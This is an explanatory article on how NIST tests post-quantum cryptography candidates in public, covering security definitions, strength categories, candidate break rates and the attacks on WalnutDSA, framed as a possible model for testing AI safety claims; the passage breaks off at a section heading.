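# Is NIST's public testing of post-quantum cryptography a model for testing AI safety claims?

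## How does NIST test a proposed cryptographic scheme in public?

Post-quantum cryptography is the design of cryptographic schemes that should withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Since 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the federal government's cryptographic standards, has chosen such schemes by publishing every accepted proposal, or candidate, in full and inviting anyone to break it. AI developers also make claims that outsiders dispute, namely that a system will not or cannot cause some kind of harm. The question is how far NIST's method could test those claims.

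### Public-key cryptography and quantum computers

In older forms of encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which they must exchange before they can send encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, removes that need. Each user generates two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can then encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. In practice, the two sides mostly use public-key cryptography to agree on a short secret, then use that secret to encrypt their traffic with a faster conventional cipher. Cryptographers call a scheme for agreeing on the secret a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM.

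Digital signatures use the same kind of key pair. The owner of the private key computes a string from a message, and anyone with the public key can use that string to check that the owner signed exactly that message. Browsers use signatures to check a website's identity, and phones use them to reject forged software updates.

Both uses depend on a hard mathematical problem, one that is easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to solve. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the two primes from their product on an ordinary computer. The widely used scheme RSA relies on this difficulty. Calling a problem "hard" is a judgement about the methods people have found so far, and it can change. In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their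 researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that now protects the internet.

Quantum computers threaten today's public-key schemes. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a quantum algorithm that would efficiently factor large numbers and solve the discrete logarithm problem. Most public-key standards rely on the difficulty of one of these two problems. In its *Request for Comments on Post-Quantum Cryptography Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* (2016), NIST warned that large quantum computers would completely break its standards for signatures and key establishment. It wanted replacements in use well before such machines exist, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later.

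The replacement schemes must be based on problems that quantum computers do not appear to solve much faster than ordinary computers do. Many candidates rely on the difficulty of finding a point very close to a given position in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Others rely on the difficulty of correcting errors in a random-looking code or solving large systems of quadratic equations.

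Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength by how much work the best known attack takes. A scheme has "128 bits of security" if that attack takes about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) basic steps, the effort of trying every key of a cipher with a 128-bit key, and each extra bit of security doubles the work.

### What counts as a successful attack

An estimate of the computing resources an attack needs is useful only once everyone agrees on what the attacker is trying to do. A security definition states what an attacker may do and what counts as winning, usually in the form of a game. For signatures, NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of the call for proposals, names existential unforgeability under an adaptive chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA).

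1. The user generates a key pair and hands the attacker the public key. The attacker also knows every detail of the scheme.
2. The attacker chooses a message, whatever its content, and the user signs it.
3. The attacker repeats this at will, choosing each new message in the light of the signatures already received. NIST assumes a limit of 2^64 signed messages, though it may also consider attacks that need more.
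4. The attacker produces one message together with a signature on it.
5. The attacker wins if the signature passes the public check and the user never signed that message during the game.

These terms favor the attacker. No real user would sign billions of messages chosen by an enemy, and the forged message may be gibberish, since "existential" means that a forgery on any message counts. A scheme that survives under these terms is therefore safe to use in settings its designers did not foresee. Disputes are also easy to settle, because anyone with the public key and the list of signed messages can check a forgery quickly, without having to decide whether it would have done damage.

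Under a stricter variant, SUF-CMA, the attacker also wins by producing a new signature on a message the user has already signed. John Preuß Mattsson, replying on the mailing list to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), welcomed NIST's decision to aim for this variant in all general-purpose signatures. In the game for encryption, the attacker submits two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, may have other ciphertexts decrypted, and must guess with better odds than a coin toss which message was encrypted.

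NIST told submitters that these definitions stated which attacks it would treat as relevant, but it did not require a proof that a scheme meets them. Proofs in this field generally rest on unproven assumptions, although a good one can rule out whole classes of attack or tie a new scheme to an older and better studied problem. The definitions also leave out some dangers. An attacker may learn a key by timing a device or measuring its power consumption, and a programmer may use a scheme wrongly. NIST listed resistance to both as desirable, but conceded that resistance to misuse was "ill-defined".

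### How hard an attack must be

A security claim also states how much computation an attacker needs to win the game. NIST expected these estimates to be very uncertain, because nobody could predict new quantum algorithms or the speed of future quantum computers. It therefore used five broad categories instead of exact bit counts, and tied each one to the computation needed to attack a well-understood cryptographic standard. A parameter set (the key sizes, dimensions and other concrete values a scheme runs with) belongs to the lowest category if every attack on it takes at least as much computation as searching for an AES-128 key. AES-128 is the 128-bit-key version of AES, the US government's standard cipher.

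| Category | An attack must cost at least as much as | NIST's estimate, in classical gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key search on AES-128 | 2^143 |
| 2 | Collision search on SHA3-256 | 2^146 |
| 3 | Key search on AES-192 | 2^207 |
| 4 | Collision search on SHA3-384 | 2^210 |
| 5 | Key search on AES-256 | 2^272 |

A gate is one elementary operation on bits. The figure for category 1 exceeds 2^128 because testing a single key takes many gates, about 2^15 (33,000) on these numbers. SHA3 is a family of hash functions, which condense data into short fingerprints, and a collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint. NIST separately estimated that finding an AES-128 key with a quantum computer would take 2^170 gates divided by the longest chain of consecutive steps the machine can perform. If that limit is 2^40 steps, roughly what the designs envisaged at the time could perform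 in a year, the search takes 2^130 quantum gates.

*Update on category 1 security* (Perlner, 2020), a message from NIST's team to the public mailing list, estimated the cost of 2^143 operations from the price of bitcoin-mining equipment. The total was about 2^64 dollars, or 18 quintillion, most of it for energy. Solar panels covering the whole surface of the earth would take about 500 years to collect that much energy. The team put the cost at six to ten orders of magnitude beyond what a nation state might afford.

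Perlner wrote because designers of lattice schemes kept asking which parameters met category 1, and the team's short answer was that it was not sure yet. Many of the best attacks need an enormous memory, and the total work they require depends on how one counts fetching data from it. Kirk Fleming replied in the thread with estimates for an attack on the smallest version of Classic McEliece, a candidate that relies on error-correcting codes. The attack takes 2^142.5 operations if memory access counts as no work, which is just under the category 1 threshold, and 2^160.4 if the work per access grows with the square root of the memory's size. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had submitted several candidates, called it "astonishing" that NIST still had no clear and stable metrics four years into the process.

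The problem persisted when NIST set the parameters of Kyber, the KEM it selected in 2022. NIST's *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* called the smallest version "a very close call". If only gates are counted, its security might be a few bits below that of AES-128. Bernstein's complaint was fair, because a threshold without an agreed unit leads to argument over borderline cases, which are the ones it is needed to settle. But the argument was about attacks that would take far more computation than anyone could perform, and neither side disputed what counted as a forged signature or a decrypted message.

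### What submitters must publish

NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* set out what every submission had to contain. The core was a complete written specification, with every operation, equation and table needed to implement the scheme. Submitters had to justify their important design decisions and explain where any constants came from, to help rule out a hidden back door. They also had to provide test values, which are fixed inputs with their expected outputs, so that outsiders could check that their own implementations matched the intended scheme.

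Item 2.B.4 of the rules requires submitters to make a security claim for each parameter set, naming the security definition it meets and its strength category, and to give their reasons. NIST advised all submitters to be somewhat conservative in these claims, and especially so if the computation needed for the best known attack had recently dropped a good deal or was poorly understood.

Item 2.B.5 requires submitters to summarise the known attacks on their scheme, estimate the computing resources each would need, and list published work on the scheme's security. Readers can then check whether the submitters left out a relevant paper or made an attack look harder than it is. The statement cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. About half of the first 69 candidates have since been broken, meaning that someone published an attack showing that the scheme falls short of its stated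 security target.

NIST also encouraged submitters to publish parameter sets that were deliberately too weak for use. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2^140 steps, so claims about such attacks rest on calculations, which can be wrong in either direction. Cryptanalysts, the people who study how to break schemes, can run the attack on weak versions and measure how the running time grows as the parameters get larger. This gives them practice and exposes optimistic estimates early.

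All this publication follows from a rule that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. He wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a scheme must stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, because enemies capture equipment and engineers take software apart. Replacing a design across millions of devices takes years, whereas a user can replace a lost key in seconds.

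If a scheme is secure in Kerckhoffs's sense, its designers can publish it without weakening it, and everyone able to find a flaw can then look for one. A scheme that publication makes unsafe did not meet its security claim. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that cryptographic systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

### From posting to decision

NIST first checks whether each submission is complete. It received 50 packages for its later competition for signature schemes and accepted 40. According to Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, the reviewers checked only whether the written specification, code, test values and intellectual property statements were in order. They did not consider security or existing cryptanalysis. Acceptance as a candidate therefore shows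 only that a package is complete enough for other people to attack.

NIST then posts each package on its website for anyone to download, and a round of public review begins. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, the web page for the candidates now under review, has a link beside each one for sending an official comment. NIST posts all relevant comments in full. Comments from subscribers to its public mailing list, pqc-forum, also go to the whole list, so the designers and their competitors receive word of an attack at the same time.

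The signature scheme SNOVA illustrates the process. It is a variant of Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), which relies on systems of quadratic equations and which cryptographers have studied for 25 years. SNOVA's designers added algebraic structure to shrink UOV's very large public keys. They submitted the scheme to NIST by the June 2023 deadline, and the submission went online that summer. During the first round, two pairs of researchers, Yasuhiko Ikematsu with Rika Akiyama and Peigen Li with Jintai Ding, published attacks that affected some of the parameter sets. The SNOVA team announced new parameters in an official comment. Ward Beullens then published a further attack. The original parameter sets that withstood all of these attacks were the ones with the smallest public keys.

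Alagic and colleagues wrote that this history made NIST doubt SNOVA's security more than that of comparable schemes. NIST still kept SNOVA in the process because the surviving versions had the smallest public keys of any UOV-based scheme and looked worth further study.

Most of these attackers had their own schemes in the competition. According to NIST's submitter lists for the third round, Ikematsu and Akiyama are on the team behind QR-UOV, another attempt to shrink UOV's keys. Beullens is on the teams of three competing candidates, and Ding and Li are among SNOVA's own submitters. NIST doesn't pay for attacks, but experts in the same mathematics have a strong motive to read each other's work closely, because they are competing for few places and a published attack builds a cryptographer's reputation.

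Submitters may repair their schemes between rounds. Teams that reached the second round of the signature process had until January 17, 2025 to submit corrected specifications and code. NIST also brings designers and attackers together in person. Its regularly updated page *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences on the process between April 2018 and September 2025.

Each repair to a scheme produces a version that fewer people have examined. In a message to the mailing list, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) thanked the community for analysing the heavily revised candidates in particular, and asked for more attempts to break them and find errors in their proofs. Liu added that past attacks had helped determine which schemes became standards and had led to corrections of design mistakes in schemes that NIST later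 standardised.

NIST makes the final decision itself. It puts security first, then speed and size, then practical matters such as simplicity and patents. In judging security, it considers how much competent analysis a scheme has received, as well as any attacks that fall short of the stated target but cast doubt on the underlying problem. Alagic and colleagues acknowledged that some of the candidates they advanced had attracted little or no published cryptanalysis, so the lack of a known break was weak evidence that those schemes were secure. At the end of each round, NIST publishes a status report with its reasons. The first-round report on signatures concentrates on why candidates advanced and gives no detailed justification for dropping the others, which makes the rejections harder for outsiders to check.

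### The two competitions so far

NIST has run the process twice. It modelled the first on the public competitions that produced AES and SHA-3, and opened it to both encryption and signature schemes. The second is for signature schemes only.

| Stage | Main process | Additional signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | December 2016 | September 2022 |
| Submissions received | 82 (late 2017) | 50 (June 2023) |
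| Accepted for round 1 | 69 (December 2017) | 40 (July 2023) |
| Advanced to round 2 | 26 (January 2019) | 14 (October 2024) |
| Advanced to round 3 | 15 (July 2020) | 9 (May 2026) |
| Selected for standardisation | 4 (July 2022) | None yet |

NIST received 82 submissions, according to *The First NIST Post Quantum Cryptographic Standards* (2022), a white paper by PQShield, a company that sells post-quantum products. NIST accepted 69 of them, 49 for encryption or key establishment and 20 for signatures. Alagic, Apon and colleagues announced the four winners in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*: Kyber for encryption and key establishment, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. NIST kept four other key-encapsulation mechanisms under review in a fourth round and chose one of them, HQC, in March 2025.

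NIST published finished standards for Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ on August 13, 2024, nearly eight years after the call for proposals (NIST, 2024). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how technology products and services are to move to the new schemes, under an executive order that directs federal agencies to start with their most sensitive systems.

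NIST opened the second competition because three of the first competition's four winners rely on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes keys smaller and computation faster. One mathematical advance could weaken all three at once, and the fourth round contained no signature schemes to fall back on. In *Standardization of Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (2022), NIST asked mainly for general-purpose signature schemes that don't use structured lattices. It would consider another structured-lattice scheme only if that scheme clearly outperformed Dilithium and Falcon or offered substantial extra security.

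Nine candidates advanced to the third round in May 2026: FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. NIST expects the round to last about two years, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it on July 29, 2026, leaving eight candidates (The Hacker News, 2026). Four of the eight, MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV, are based on systems of quadratic equations, and NIST has indicated that it is unlikely to standardise any of them without another round.

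Researchers continue to attack the standards after they are finished. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems with a group of outside cryptographers. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks. The cryptographers expected others to improve the attack, though, and urged NIST to standardise schemes with more varied foundations, even if they were somewhat less efficient. On December 3 NIST (2026) replied that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

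## How often were candidates broken, and what had they said about known attacks?

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracked all 69 candidates that NIST accepted in 2017. By November 1, 2023, cryptanalysts had broken 33 of them, or 48%. They broke 21 during the first round of review and 12 of the remaining 48 later. NIST had chosen 10 of those 12 for its second round.

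Bernstein was a competitor in NIST's process and a critic of it, so it matters how he counted. His paper includes the data file and scripts behind the tallies, so anyone who disagrees with a classification can change it and recount. He also compared his first-round results with another public list and looked into every difference. NIST's slides list the same broken candidates, apart from three.

### What Bernstein counted as a break

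A candidate counts as broken if someone has publicly shown that its smallest parameter set is easier to defeat than AES-128. The attack must win the game in the security definition that the submitters named. Bernstein looked only at the versions submitted in 2017, not later repairs, and ignored programming errors and attacks that use timing or hardware faults.

He counted a candidate as unbroken whenever the case was doubtful. Doubt arises easily because the resources a complicated attack needs are hard to calculate, and NIST never fixed a unit for measuring them. For example, Kyber's designers estimated that an attack on a later version of their smallest parameter set would take 2^151 gates, and allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2^16 in either direction. NIST's figure for AES-128, 2^143 gates, lies inside that range, so Kyber counts as unbroken.

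Several published attacks therefore don't appear in the total. Cryptanalysts broke revised versions of qTESLA and MQDSS, but the attacks did not work on the 2017 versions. Bernstein himself had disputed a claim by the designers of FrodoKEM, a lattice scheme, that it met its security targets "with a large margin". His attack still needed more computation than breaking AES-128, so FrodoKEM also counts as unbroken. On the other hand, looking only at the smallest parameter set makes some candidates look worse. The attack on RLCE-KEM works on its short keys but not on all of its longer ones, so a user willing to accept longer keys might have been safe.

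Most of the candidates were broken by a wide margin. In 20 of the 33 cases, someone demonstrated the attack. Matthieu Lequesne and Jean-Pierre Tillich recovered the secret in Edon-K in less than a minute, and one attack on CFPKM ran faster than the legitimate user's software. For 12 other candidates, the evidence is an estimate of how many operations an attack would take, ranging from 2^35 to about 2^97. The remaining candidate, EMBLEM, misses the AES-128 threshold by only about 7 bits, and its break is the only one that a different way of counting operations could plausibly undo.

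None of the 33 breaks came from a quantum attack, although the competition was meant to find cryptography that resists quantum computers. Bernstein suggests that NIST's rules may be partly responsible. For almost all candidates, the best known attacks came closer to the threshold for ordinary computers than to the one for quantum computers, so cryptanalysts looking for a break had more to gain from improving non-quantum attacks.

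### How the failures were distributed

The first attacks came within days. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, put the number of candidates under attack at 8 by the end of December 2017, the month NIST accepted them. A year later, speakers at the hacker congress 35C3 (2018) put it at 22. That is one more than Bernstein's 21 for the whole first round, but the speakers counted candidates with attacks, a looser standard than his.

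| Group | Candidates | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round candidates | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Survived round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Survived, and NIST chose them for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Survived, but NIST passed them over | 20 | 2 | 10% |

NIST's second-round list had 26 names, not 28, because some teams had merged their schemes, which Bernstein counted separately. He left out Round5 and a revised Picnic because they differed from the 2017 versions in ways that mattered for security.

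These rates are much higher than one might hope. Bernstein compared them with the expectation that at least 90% of the candidates NIST selected would be secure. If each of the 28 had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of 10 or more failures would be about 1 in 4,000. The true rates may be higher still, since the table omits any undiscovered or unpublished attacks.

### Did NIST choose worse than chance?

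The candidates that NIST kept for the second round failed more often than the ones it passed over. Bernstein checks whether chance could explain this, using a model in which each of the 48 survivors fails independently with the same probability and a random draw picks 28 of them. Whatever that probability is, the chance that at least 10 of the 28 fail while no more than 12 of the 48 fail is at most 0.75%. He concludes that the difference is statistically significant.

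The 0.75% figure overstates the evidence because it includes the chance that so few of the 48 would fail in total, which has nothing to do with how NIST chose. A more direct test is to take the 12 failures as given and calculate the chance that a random draw of 28 from the 48 would include at least 10 of them, which is about 4%.

Bernstein concedes a more serious weakness in that the failures were not independent. NIST kept four schemes, LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, that rely on closely related problems about error-correcting codes, and the same paper broke all four. Counting them as one candidate with one failure raises the 4% to about 13%. LEDAkem and LEDApkc were also broken together, and merging them too raises it to about 19%. This correction is crude, because many of the unbroken schemes also resemble each other. But a result that chance would produce about one time in five is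 weak evidence that NIST chose badly.

Bernstein still finds it plausible that NIST's selection process favored weaker schemes. NIST may have given more weight to speed than to security, and faster schemes may tend to be weaker. He also offers a more innocent explanation, that cryptanalysts spent more time on the schemes NIST had selected and so found more of their flaws. If that is right, the 20 rejected schemes may look safer only because they were studied less. Attacks on six more of them would be enough to reverse the order in the table.

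The public record doesn't settle the matter. NIST's report on the first round gives no weights for the features it considered and does not discuss the schemes it rejected. NIST's slides dismiss three of the 20 as too inefficient and give no reasons for the other 17. The count does show that selection by NIST's experts didn't guarantee a scheme was secure, since over a third of the schemes they picked were broken within five years.

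### What a known-attack statement asserts

All 33 broken candidates had come with a known-attack statement, the summary NIST requires of known attacks and the resources they need. The statement covers a finite list of attacks, but the separate security claim is that every attack, including any not yet invented, needs at least as many resources as the stated target.

A known-attack statement can therefore be accurate even if the security claim is false, because a new attack may later break the scheme. Other candidates failed because of errors that a careful reader could in principle have found on the day NIST posted the submissions. Bernstein summarises each attack in enough detail to tell some of these cases apart.

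A new attack broke the four code-based schemes together. These schemes protect a message by adding errors to it, and they measure the size of the errors by the rank of a matrix instead of by the number of wrong symbols. Algebraic attacks on such schemes turn the decoding problem into a system of polynomial equations, and in 2020 Magali Bardet and seven colleagues improved them. By their estimates, which Bernstein carried over to the similar 2017 versions, the improved attacks take between 2^70 and 2^93 operations. A submitter in 2017 could have listed the older algebraic attacks with the correct number of operations, but could not have listed the improved version.

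LUOV, a signature scheme that builds on Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), was broken in a similar way. Jintai Ding and three colleagues devised a nested subset differential attack and used it to forge a signature in under 210 minutes. They ran it on a parameter set somewhat smaller than any in the 2017 submission, but Bernstein regards that submission as clearly broken too. New attacks also broke SIKE and Rainbow after more than four years of public review.

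Bernstein classes EMBLEM as broken because the standard attack on lattice schemes needs too little computation against its small parameters. He cites no attack designed for EMBLEM. By a common rough measure, the standard attack needs 2^76 iterations against EMBLEM, compared with 2^113 against the original Kyber. Scaling down from estimates for Kyber, and making a generous allowance for memory use, he estimates that the attack takes between 2^96 and 2^136 gates. That whole range is below 2^143, although he admits that a more precise calculation might change the verdict.

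The signature scheme Picnic probably belongs with EMBLEM. Itai Dinur and Niv Nadler used a multi-target attack, a kind already familiar to cryptographers, in which the attacker works on many signatures at once and needs to succeed with only one. Recovering a key takes 2^86 operations with 2^35 signatures and 2^64 operations with 2^57 signatures. On those figures, doubling the number of signatures halves the work. Both signature counts are within NIST's limit of 2^64, so the designers needed to allow for them.

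HILA5's submitters claimed that it met IND-CCA, a security definition for encryption in which the attacker may ask for ciphertexts other than the target to be decrypted. Bernstein and three colleagues showed that this was false with an attack that needed fewer than 6,000 such queries. The scheme may still have been useful. As a speaker at 35C3 pointed out, NIST also allowed systems that use each key only once, and an attacker cannot send thousands of queries to a key that its owner has discarded.

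The same thing happened to NTS-KEM, but no one published the flaw during the first round. Tung Chou's attack, published in 2020, was fast and worked on both the first-round and second-round versions, so the claim had been false from the start. Giophantus made a weaker claim, which was also false. It claimed only that an attacker without any decryptions could not tell which of two messages a ciphertext contained. Ward Beullens, Wouter Castryck and Frederik Vercauteren could tell with an advantage of about 90%, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 100. In cases like these, a list of known attacks is little help because the mistake is in the security claim itself.

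Whether an attack counted as a break depended on what the submitters had claimed. During the first round, researchers presented a fast attack on LEDAkem and LEDApkc that used decryption queries, much like the one on HILA5. It didn't count as a break, because the LEDA teams had never claimed that their schemes could resist such queries.

Both schemes were later broken for another reason. Some of their keys are much weaker than others, and an attack that takes about as much computation as 2^49 AES operations recovers roughly one key in 2^48. An attacker who keeps trying different keys therefore needs about 2^97 operations for each one recovered. That is far too many for anyone to carry out, but far below the 256-bit security target for the parameter set attacked.

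Bernstein's survey records the attacks but not what each submission had said beforehand, so it can't show how many of the 33 known-attack statements were accurate. The cases above show only that a submission could make an accurate statement and still fail, and that existing knowledge could have exposed the causes of some failures.

### What the statements and the first round could tell a reader

In early 2018, the presence of a known-attack statement could not help a reader predict which of the 69 candidates would last, because NIST required one from every candidate. All 33 that were later broken had one, and so did the other 36. Learning that a candidate had a statement therefore left its chance of a later break at 33 in 69, or 48%.

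Candidates that survived the first round were less likely to be broken than candidates overall. Of all 69 candidates, 33 (48%) were broken. All 36 unbroken candidates survived the first round, but only 12 of the broken ones did, so 12 of the 48 survivors (25%) were broken.

At least part of this drop from 48% to 25% was inevitable because, as Bernstein points out, removing broken schemes from a group lowers the share of broken schemes in it. A fairer test is how quickly the survivors were broken afterwards, and by that test they were harder to break. Cryptanalysts broke 30% of the candidates during the 13 months of the first round, then 25% of those that remained over the next 57 months. The rate fell from about 28% a year to about 6% a year.

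Some of that decline may reflect a loss of interest in the schemes that NIST had rejected. Yet the rate was still only about 9% a year among the 28 it kept, which presumably received the most attention. A year of open attack evidently removed many of the weakest schemes. Survival was evidence of strength but far from proof, since a quarter of the survivors were broken in under five years.

None of this shows that the statements were useless, because every submission had to include one and there is no group without them for comparison. Having to write down the known attacks may have led some designers to choose larger parameters or to drop a weak scheme before submitting it. The statements also gave reviewers a starting point.

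What a submission said about known attacks might predict whether it was broken, even though the presence of such a statement does not. One could compare submissions by their security margin over the best known attack, or by how recently that attack had improved. Bernstein suggests testing whether any of the features that NIST considered correlated with security. He notes that some would be easy to measure, such as the number of pages of security analysis or how often the word "conservative" appears.

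### Breaks among the additional signature candidates

The first-round report by Alagic and colleagues confirms that NIST kept the requirement for its second competition. It doesn't give the number of signature candidates, out of 40, that cryptanalysts broke. ISARA's *NIST's Post-Quantum Signature On-Ramp Process*, a company blog post written shortly before NIST's conference in April 2024, counted 13 "total breaks" less than a year after NIST published the submissions.

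ISARA doesn't define a total break, so its figure is only roughly comparable with Bernstein's. Still, 13 of 40 is 33%, close to the 30% that were broken in the first round of the original competition. Six more years of experience had not visibly made submitters better at judging their own schemes, though their task was harder this time because NIST's preference for schemes without structured lattices pushed them towards less familiar mathematics.

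Alagic and colleagues describe one clear case in which designers misjudged how much work an attack would take. The designers of SDitH, a candidate based on error-correcting codes, overestimated its security by a few bits because they overlooked the effect of problems with more than one solution, any of which would serve an attacker. They changed the parameters so that the expected number of solutions was below 1.1, and the scheme moved on to the next round.

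QR-UOV shrinks UOV's keys with an algebraic structure called a quotient ring. The same report warns that cryptanalysts had already broken an earlier scheme that relied on quotient rings and had attacked another candidate in the same competition that used them. NIST kept QR-UOV for its performance but said its structure needed further study.

More attacks on this family followed. Thom Wiggers of PQShield maintains a public comparison of the signature candidates, and his *History* logs changes to their security status. A 2025 attack reduced the security of one MAYO parameter set to about 113 bits, below the 128-bit threshold, and Wiggers marked that set as broken. The same attack reduced the security margins of three UOV parameter sets. After a related attack in 2026, he marked six SNOVA parameter sets as broken and put warnings on two more.

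These entries can't simply be added to Bernstein's count, because they concern individual parameter sets, some revised since 2023, and use a threshold of 128 bits rather than NIST's 2^143 gates. But they repeat the pattern of the four code-based schemes, in which one line of attack damages several related candidates at once. NIST nevertheless kept MAYO, SNOVA and UOV for the third round and invited updated specifications from all the teams. HAWK, the only lattice scheme to advance, was withdrawn after a separate attack.

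## What happened to the group-based candidate that said it resisted earlier attacks?

WalnutDSA was one of the 20 signature schemes that NIST accepted in 2017. It was based on the mathematics of braid groups, like several earlier schemes that cryptanalysts had broken. Its designers argued that the old attacks did not work on WalnutDSA, and the people who later broke it largely agreed. Four teams published new attacks between November 2017 and November 2018, and the designers responded to each attack with repairs.

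### Braids and E-multiplication

A braid can be pictured as several strings that hang side by side from a bar, cross over or under their neighbours a number of times, and are tied at their lower ends to a second bar. Two braids count as the same if sliding the strings, without cutting or untying them, turns one into the other. Attaching one braid to the bottom of another makes a third, and every braid has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection with this kind of structure a group.

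Braid groups with three or more strings are non-commutative, which means that the order in which braids are combined can change the result, unlike the order in which ordinary numbers are multiplied. For example, crossing the first string over the second and then the second over the third gives a different braid from making those crossings in the opposite order.

The hope that braids might resist quantum computers rests on this property. Shor's algorithm finds a hidden regularity in a commutative group, and nobody knows an efficient quantum method that does the same in non-commutative groups generally. Anshel, Atkins and colleagues argued in *WalnutDSA* (2020), the designers' fullest account of their scheme, that braid groups are also infinite and that researchers have made no progress on finding such regularities in infinite groups with a quantum computer. This argument covers only quantum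 attacks, and all the attacks on WalnutDSA ran on ordinary computers.

The scheme's central component is E-multiplication, which Iris Anshel and three colleagues introduced in 2005. It turns a braid into a matrix, a square table of numbers. The computer starts with a fixed table and reads the braid one crossing at a time. At each crossing, it changes a few columns by a rule that depends on which strings are crossing, then records that the two strings have swapped places. The numbers come from a finite set, so the table stays the same size however long the braid is. Even a very small processor can do this quickly. The designers believed that finding a braid that produces a given table was infeasible, which would make E-multiplication a one-way function, easy to compute but hard to reverse.

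In the version submitted to NIST, the private key is a pair of secret braids and the public key contains their tables. A signature is a long braid with the encoded message in the middle and material from the secret braids on either side. The signer adds "cloaking elements", stretches of braid that don't change the result of E-multiplication, and then rewrites the whole braid in an equivalent form to hide where each part begins and ends. Anyone can check the signature by applying E-multiplication and comparing tables.

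The scheme therefore needed more than a one-way function. It also had to stop attackers from combining old signatures into new ones or separating a signature into its parts. Attackers eventually did all of these things.

### The record of earlier braid schemes

Cryptographers had been proposing braid schemes for about 20 years. The best-known early ones, which Anshel, Anshel and Goldfeld published in 1999 and Ko and colleagues in 2000, relied on variants of the conjugacy search problem. In this problem, someone puts a secret braid before a known braid and the secret's inverse after it, and the attacker must recover the secret from the result. Researchers found several ways to do so. Some used braid lengths as a guide, and others translated the problem into linear algebra. According to *A Practical Cryptanalysis of WalnutDSA* (Hart, Kim and colleagues, 2018), these techniques made the early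 schemes impractical.

SecureRF, which owned WalnutDSA, had also promoted the Algebraic Eraser, an earlier scheme built on E-multiplication that lets two devices agree on a secret key. Kalka, Teicher and Tsaban attacked it in 2008, and Ben-Zvi, Blackburn and Tsaban broke a version of it in 2016. Members of the WalnutDSA team replied to the first group in 2012 and the second in 2016, both times with a paper whose title began "Defeating the".

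In an account of WalnutDSA, Anshel, Atkins and colleagues (2018) wrote that all attacks on E-multiplication so far had running times that grew exponentially and had been "readily addressed and defeated". A moderate increase in the parameters can put an exponential attack out of reach, but the attack can still be fast at the sizes actually proposed. For example, the first attack on WalnutDSA took about two minutes, although its running time also grew exponentially.

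The designers' narrower claim, that the older attacks did not carry over to Walnut, held up better. Beullens and Blackburn noted in *Practical attacks against the Walnut digital signature scheme* (2018) that the linear-algebra techniques behind the most convincing earlier attacks did not seem to apply.

### Forgeries in two minutes, and the first repair

Hart and colleagues attacked the version of WalnutDSA that SecureRF had published before entering NIST's process. They could forge a signature on any message by combining a few valid signatures on random messages, without reversing E-multiplication or solving the conjugacy problem.

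The forgeries were so long that a verifier could easily reject them. Those that took two minutes to compute were 2^35 (34 billion) times as long as a genuine signature, and those that took five minutes were 2^25 (34 million) times as long. Genuine signatures in the later NIST submission averaged about 650 bytes, so a forgery 2^25 times as long would fill about 22 gigabytes.

Hart's team emailed the designers on October 17, 2017, and the designers acknowledged two days later that the attack worked. The two sides agreed to delay publication until late November, and Hart's team posted its paper on November 30. SecureRF told the team that its products had always limited the length of signatures. Before submitting the scheme to NIST, the designers also replaced its single private braid with two different ones. The mathematical argument behind the attack required a single braid, so it no longer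 applied.

That repair lasted about six weeks. In an official comment to NIST on January 15, 2018, Ward Beullens showed that a modified version of the attack also worked with two braids, though the forgeries were about twice as long. A length limit was now the only remaining defense against the attack, but the updated design did not include one, as Beullens and Blackburn pointed out. The software submitted to NIST was safe from this attack only because it stored a signature's length in two bytes, which capped the length at about 65,000 crossings.

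Two more comments followed within three weeks. Simon Blackburn calculated that the parameters meant to give 128 bits of security gave only about 108 against a generic search, and the designers increased the number of strings from 8 to 10 in response. Beullens then reported that the method for turning messages into braids produced far too little variety, and the designers replaced that method.

Beullens and Blackburn used this lack of variety to find two messages that shared every valid signature, which took about an hour on a desktop computer. One message asked for free chocolate chip cookies and the other for gluten-free raisin cookies. An attacker who obtained a signature on the first could present it as a signature on the second, which is enough to win the EUF-CMA game. Because the forgery was a genuine signature on another message, no limit on signature length could exclude it.

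### Reversing the one-way function

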